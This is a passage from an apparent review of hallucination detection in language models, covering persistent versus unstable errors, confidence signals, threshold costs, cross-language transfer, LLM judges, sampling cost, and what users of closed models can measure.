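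The training clearly contributes to the increase, but the special chat format of the prompts seems to contribute at least as much. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test on three of the assistant models without the chat format, about half of the increase remained for Mistral 7B, about a third for Qwen3 8B, and only 15% for the Llama model. They nevertheless argue that the training causes most of the increase.

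A model can also be certain of a wrong answer to a question that it usually gets right. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. It then put each question in a new context, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model gave a wrong answer. In 10% to 40% of these errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated certain from uncertain answers. A follow-up by the same group, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), reports a range of 9% to 43%.

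High-certainty errors recurred across contexts more often than expected by chance. With Mistral 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, for example, the sets of these errors in two different contexts overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for random sets of errors of the same size.

Repeating the prompt from the child would usually produce the same false answer, so the inconsistency score would be low, but asking the question plainly would produce the right answer. Comparing answers across prompts should therefore detect this kind of error better than taking more samples from a single prompt. It would not help with a myth that the model repeats under every wording.

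A user could instead ask the model how sure it is, but the evidence on this is mixed. Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence predicted correctness on 100 trivia questions with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.94 for two models. Agreement with three extra samples did much worse, with AUCs of 0.77 and 0.79. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on harder reasoning questions and found that stated confidence did not reliably separate correct answers from hallucinations; one DeepSeek model was almost equally confident in both.

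### Whether persistent errors are more severe

Persistent errors can be considered more severe because they are more likely to create misplaced confidence and cause harm. Someone who doubts an answer can ask again. If the model chooses among five false answers with equal probability, the second answer will differ from the first 80% of the time, which gives the person a reason to check. When the model repeats the same false answer, the person gets no such warning. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) describes errors that remain even when the user asks the model to reconsider. Persistent errors also reach more people in the same form, and Ganesh and colleagues argue that they can therefore spread misinformation.

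One of their medical examples is about a pregnant woman being tested for Lyme disease. Llama3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct both chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, instead of amoxicillin. When the order of the options changed, Llama3-8B switched to other answers, but Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline. A doctor would have to rate the two original answers as equally severe because they are the same. Llama3-8B's answer would get a much higher inconsistency score, although Llama3-8B-Instruct's is harder for a user to catch.

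Unstable errors may well contain more false content than persistent ones, as in the wholly fabricated GPT-3 biographies, where the model probably invented a different life each time. Persistent errors often stay close to the truth. For example, one in TruthfulQA is the claim that Rosa Parks was the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement. She did refuse, but Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier.

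This pattern has many exceptions. The near-certain errors that Huang and colleagues counted were most common for fairly obscure subjects, with 10 to 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month, so many were probably inventions rather than popular myths. Chauhan (2026) also found in *DECK* that models gave confident, repeatable answers to unanswerable questions, and that no detector based on their output did much better than chance. Unstable errors can also be small. Many of the Med-HALT questions on which Llama3-8B-Instruct kept changing its answer were numerical, such as whether a stage of labour has stalled after one, one and a half or two hours.

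None of these studies asked people to grade the severity of persistent and unstable errors, so the argument relies on examples and indirect evidence. The GPT-3 biographies come closest to a test. SelfCheckGPT's best version ranked major errors in them above minor ones somewhat more often than chance would, which suggests that errors of greater extent were a little less stable. To study likely harm, researchers could have the same model write each clinical note several more times and check whether the hallucinations that doctors graded as major recur more often than the minor ones.

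## Internal signals as detectors in practice

An internal signal becomes a detector when someone chooses a threshold and decides what to do with text that crosses it. The detector's usefulness depends on how well the signal ranks answers, how common hallucinations are, and how much harm a missed one does.

### Thresholds, costs and actions

An application can block a suspicious answer, make the model abstain, look up a source or send the text to a reviewer. Suppose that a review costs r and always catches an error, and that a hallucination nobody catches costs m. If p is the probability that an answer is hallucinated, a review is worthwhile when

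p > r / m.

If a review takes one minute and a missed error takes an hour to fix, the reviewer should check any answer with more than a 1 in 60 chance of being hallucinated. This threshold can be adjusted for likely harm even if the signal doesn't measure it. For example, a hospital could set a lower threshold for sentences that mention a drug dose.

The rule needs real probabilities, but many signals only rank answers. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, tested six detectors on 600 answers from four small open models. One detector, self-consistency, measured how much five sampled answers disagreed. Most of its scores were between 0.05 and 0.20, yet 39% to 69% of the answers in that range were hallucinated. To find out what a score means in a particular application, someone has to label a sample of answers from that application.

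Blocking answers also removes some correct ones. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) tested several signals on GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both now old. Gemini answered 28% of a set of Google search questions correctly. With a threshold chosen to maximize F1, a score based on semantic entropy kept 64% of the correct answers, and 51% of the kept answers were correct. For 1,000 questions, it would block about 548 wrong answers and 101 correct ones, and let through 172 wrong ones.

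### Thirty hallucinations in 1,000 sentences

Suppose 30 of 1,000 sentences are hallucinated. A detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Sound | 97 | 873 | 970 |
| Total | 121 | 879 | 1,000 |

Only 24 of the 121 flagged sentences (20%) are hallucinations. The detector still saves a lot of work, since 121 sentences picked at random would contain about four.

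Most detectors in published tests perform worse than this one. If the scores of hallucinated and sound sentences follow bell curves of equal width, this detector's AUC is about 0.93. A detector with an AUC of 0.75 would catch only 11 of the 30 hallucinations with the same number of false alarms. Lowering the better detector's threshold until it flags 30% of the sound sentences would catch about 28 hallucinations, but false alarms would rise from 97 to 291.

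The share of correct flags also depends on how common hallucinations are in the text (the base rate). About 73% of the sentences in GPT-3's biographies contain an error, so about 96% of the flags from a detector with the same two rates would be correct there.

Suppose that 10 of the 30 hallucinations are harmful. If the detector missed harmful and harmless hallucinations at the same rate, it would catch eight of the ten harmful ones. If all six misses were harmful, it would catch only four, or 40%, although its overall catch rate would still be 80%. This could happen if the harmful errors were mostly persistent.

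The harmful share may be even higher in practice. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports that 10 of 19 hallucinations in summaries at a Japanese hospital were major by the criteria of Asgari and colleagues.

A brief search found no medical study that reports a detector's catch rate separately for serious errors. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, sorted hallucinations about orthodontics into severity tiers, but they audited five models, not detectors. Empirical work is scarce in general. Only five of the 21 sources in the review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* were empirical. A useful test would also need many serious errors, because if a detector caught four out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its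 true catch rate would run from 12% to 74%.

### Moving to a new domain or language

A threshold that works on one kind of text can fail on another. In Cherif's tests, the models hallucinated on 93% of TruthfulQA questions, 74% of Google search questions and 2.5% of multiple-choice science questions. Thresholds tuned on TruthfulQA had an average F1 of 0.82 on the Google questions but 0.06 on the science questions. Flagging every answer to the Google questions would give an F1 of 0.85, so even the 0.82 is not evidence that the thresholds transferred successfully.

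The ranking can also fail to transfer. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) trained small neural networks on activations, attention and token probabilities from six open models. It used TruthfulQA in English, an Arabic translation of it, and HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions. GPT-4o labelled the answers as hallucinated or not. The table gives the AUCs on the two Arabic datasets.

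| Model | Arabic TruthfulQA, trained on the same | Trained on English TruthfulQA | Trained on HalluScore | HalluScore, trained on the same | Trained on Arabic TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allam | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Silma | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Ministral | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
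| Aya | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Training detectors on English instead of Arabic lowered their average AUC on Arabic TruthfulQA by 0.12, and the loss in the other direction was similar. The results varied greatly between models. Phi-4-mini's detector lost nothing when trained on English, contrary to the study's claim that such transfer always reduces performance. Silma's detector fell below an AUC of 0.5, so it tended to give sound answers higher hallucination scores than actual hallucinations.

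Changing the dataset within Arabic hurt performance less on average. For four of the six models, training on Arabic TruthfulQA gave better results on HalluScore than training on HalluScore did. Alansari and colleagues attribute this to HalluScore's harder and more ambiguous questions. Another likely reason is that HalluScore had few sound answers to train on. Judging by its F1 scores, Phi-4-mini gave only about nine sound answers among the 206 in the HalluScore test set, and the training set probably had a similar share. With so few sound answers, the AUCs on HalluScore are also imprecise.

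These tests may make transfer look easier than it is. Token probabilities were systematically lower in Arabic, so the researchers rescaled each language's features separately before testing across languages. A working detector would need a batch of answers in the new language to do the same rescaling. AUC also doesn't depend on a threshold, so even Phi-4-mini's detector might need a new threshold for Arabic.

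### Repeated answers, judges and outside evidence

Cherif also compared signals from the model with methods that use a judge or outside evidence. The labels came from automatic comparison with reference answers.

| Detector | Extra answers per question | AUC, all 600 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation, in which the model rates its own claims | 5 | 0.69 |
| Self-consistency | 5 | 0.64 |
| Entailment by the most relevant evidence in the supplied context | 0 | 0.58 |
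| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.53 |
| Automatic judge | not stated | 0.51 |
| Comparison with retrieved evidence | 0 | 0.45 |

These AUCs are hard to interpret because they pool datasets with very different hallucination rates. Predicting hallucinations only from which dataset a question came from would give an AUC of about 0.91, higher than any of the detectors. Within single datasets, self-evaluation did slightly better than self-consistency on TruthfulQA (0.71 vs. 0.68) but worse on the Google questions (0.56 vs. 0.64) and the science questions (0.72 vs. 0.93), though the science figures are based on only five hallucinations.

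The poor result for retrieved evidence probably reflects how this detector worked. It scored nearly every answer at about 0.94, so it could hardly distinguish them. Cherif also reversed the scores of three detectors, including this one, because they seemed to rank answers in the wrong order. Without the reversal, the retrieval detector's AUC would have been 0.55 instead of 0.45, slightly better than guessing. Good evidence did help in the SelfCheckGPT study, where scores based on a Wikipedia paragraph matched human ratings better than scores based on 20 samples.

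Bouchard and Chauhan likewise found that judges did worse than the model's own signals. They took 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks and generated 15 extra answers to each question. On arithmetic word problems, the best score based on repeated answers had an AUC of 0.88 for Gemini, compared with 0.51 for the best judge. But the judges were the same two old models, which newer judges may outperform, and they were told to give only a short verdict without reasoning.

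Judging is also harder without reference answers like those in the tests by Santilli and colleagues. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, six open models checked medical summaries for hallucinations, and their agreement scores with radiologists were only 0.37 to 0.55. The models missed some hallucinations and reported others that did not exist.

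### The price of extra samples

Generating each extra sample takes about as much compute as generating the original answer, and comparing the samples takes more. Checking 1,000 answers with 15 samples each means generating 15,000 more answers. None of these studies gives the cost in dollars, but they show how much the extra answers improve accuracy.

Sampling repeated answers sometimes detects hallucinations only slightly better than token probabilities, which need no extra answers and add no delay. On Bouchard and Chauhan's six benchmarks, the best score based on repeated answers beat the best one based on token probability by 0.01 to 0.07 in F1 for Gemini. Even this gap may overstate sampling's advantage, since they chose the best of six sampling scores but the best of only two token-based ones.

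Detecting hallucinations may take only a few samples from the model. *BEACON* (2026) combines several measures of disagreement, including semantic entropy and the stability of answers when the question is reworded. Its full system had an AUC of 0.81, and a reduced version with five calls to the model reached 0.78. *BEACON* describes this as 96% of full performance, but guessing would score 0.5, and the reduced version kept about 89% of the full system's gain over guessing.

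Sampling more answers does not always improve detection. Pawar and colleagues tried between 3 and 20 answers per question, and 10 gave the highest average AUC on their text datasets. The best sampling temperature depended on the task. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 increased the average AUC of their trained classifiers from 0.63 to 0.71 on questions that combine several facts, but reduced it from 0.70 to 0.46 on ambiguous questions.

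Another way to save compute is to sample extra answers only for risky questions. In Cherif's version, a classifier sends 40% of questions to the entailment method, which needs no extra answers, so the average falls from five extra answers per question to three. The reported AUC of 0.634 is an estimate, calculated by averaging three detectors' AUCs, weighted by how many questions each one receives. The true AUC could be lower because it also depends on how scores from different detectors compare with each other.

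### What users of closed models can measure

The signals differ in how much access to the model they need:

| Signal | What the user needs | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between samples | The text of several answers | Several more answers and a comparison |
| Stated confidence | The model's own rating of its answer | At most one more short reply |
| Average token probability | The probability of each token in the answer | Almost none |
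| Token entropy | The probabilities of alternative tokens too | Almost none |
| Probe | Activations, and labelled answers for training | Very little once trained |

Anyone who can send questions to a model can use the first two methods, which Li and colleagues classify as black-box because they need only the text. Probes generally require an open model, since companies don't normally reveal the activations of closed ones.

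Token probabilities fall in between, and sources disagree about whether recent models provide them. Pawar and colleagues obtained them from GPT-5.4, but only for one candidate token at each step. Entropy calculated from a single candidate is always zero, so users can measure the average token probability but not the entropy. But *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) states that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 do not provide token probabilities. The two groups may have used different settings.

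Losing the alternatives can make detection less accurate. On finance and law questions, Pawar and colleagues raised the AUC of their token-based score from 0.62 to 0.72 by using three candidates instead of one. On the near-certain answers that Huang and colleagues studied, entropy over the possible tokens had a higher AUC than agreement between samples, at 0.69 versus 0.54 for Mistral 7B and 0.73 versus 0.52 for Qwen3 8B.

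Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, trained a detector on which tokens the model considered as well as their probabilities. Adding the identities raised the average AUC from 0.67 to 0.72 on GPT-4.1, a closed model, and from 0.72 to 0.79 on three open models. When they applied detectors trained on one open model to another without retraining, the detectors that used identities beat those that used only probabilities in 17 of 18 cases.

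Users with labelled answers from their own task can combine signals. Pawar and colleagues trained classifiers on token probabilities and disagreement between samples. The best classifier had the highest AUC, or tied for it, in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, and was within 0.05 of the highest in 20. They did not test whether the classifiers transfer to a task without labels.

### Reasoning models and questions with several right answers

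*Why Don't You Know?* tested black-box signals on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which reason before they answer. It used 539 questions, each in three versions. One version had a single right answer, another had several, and the third was too vague to answer without clarification. GPT-5 judged the replies and counted any definite answer to a vague question as wrong, since the model should have asked what the user meant.

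The study's main measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as a system discards the most suspicious ones. A score of 1 means the system ranks answers perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than discarding them at random.

| Model and signal | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, with vague questions mixed in |
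|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, number of meanings among samples | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4, average similarity of samples | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4, stated confidence | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.6, number of meanings among samples | 0.34 | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.6, average similarity of samples | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.6, stated confidence | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

Disagreement between samples was still informative for questions with one right answer, but much less so for questions with several, because correct answers that differ from each other also raise an inconsistency score.

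Vague questions caused the opposite problem, inconsistency scores that were too low, because models tended to settle on one interpretation and answer consistently based on it. Stated confidence was more reliable here for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, but not for GPT-4.1, whose stated-confidence AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.66 when vague questions were mixed in.

Every signal in the table did worse on GPT-5.6 than on GPT-5.4. This may be because persistent errors make up more of the newer model's mistakes, but the study did not test this. A brief search found no such tests on models newer than GPT-5.6, so it is unclear whether the decline continues.
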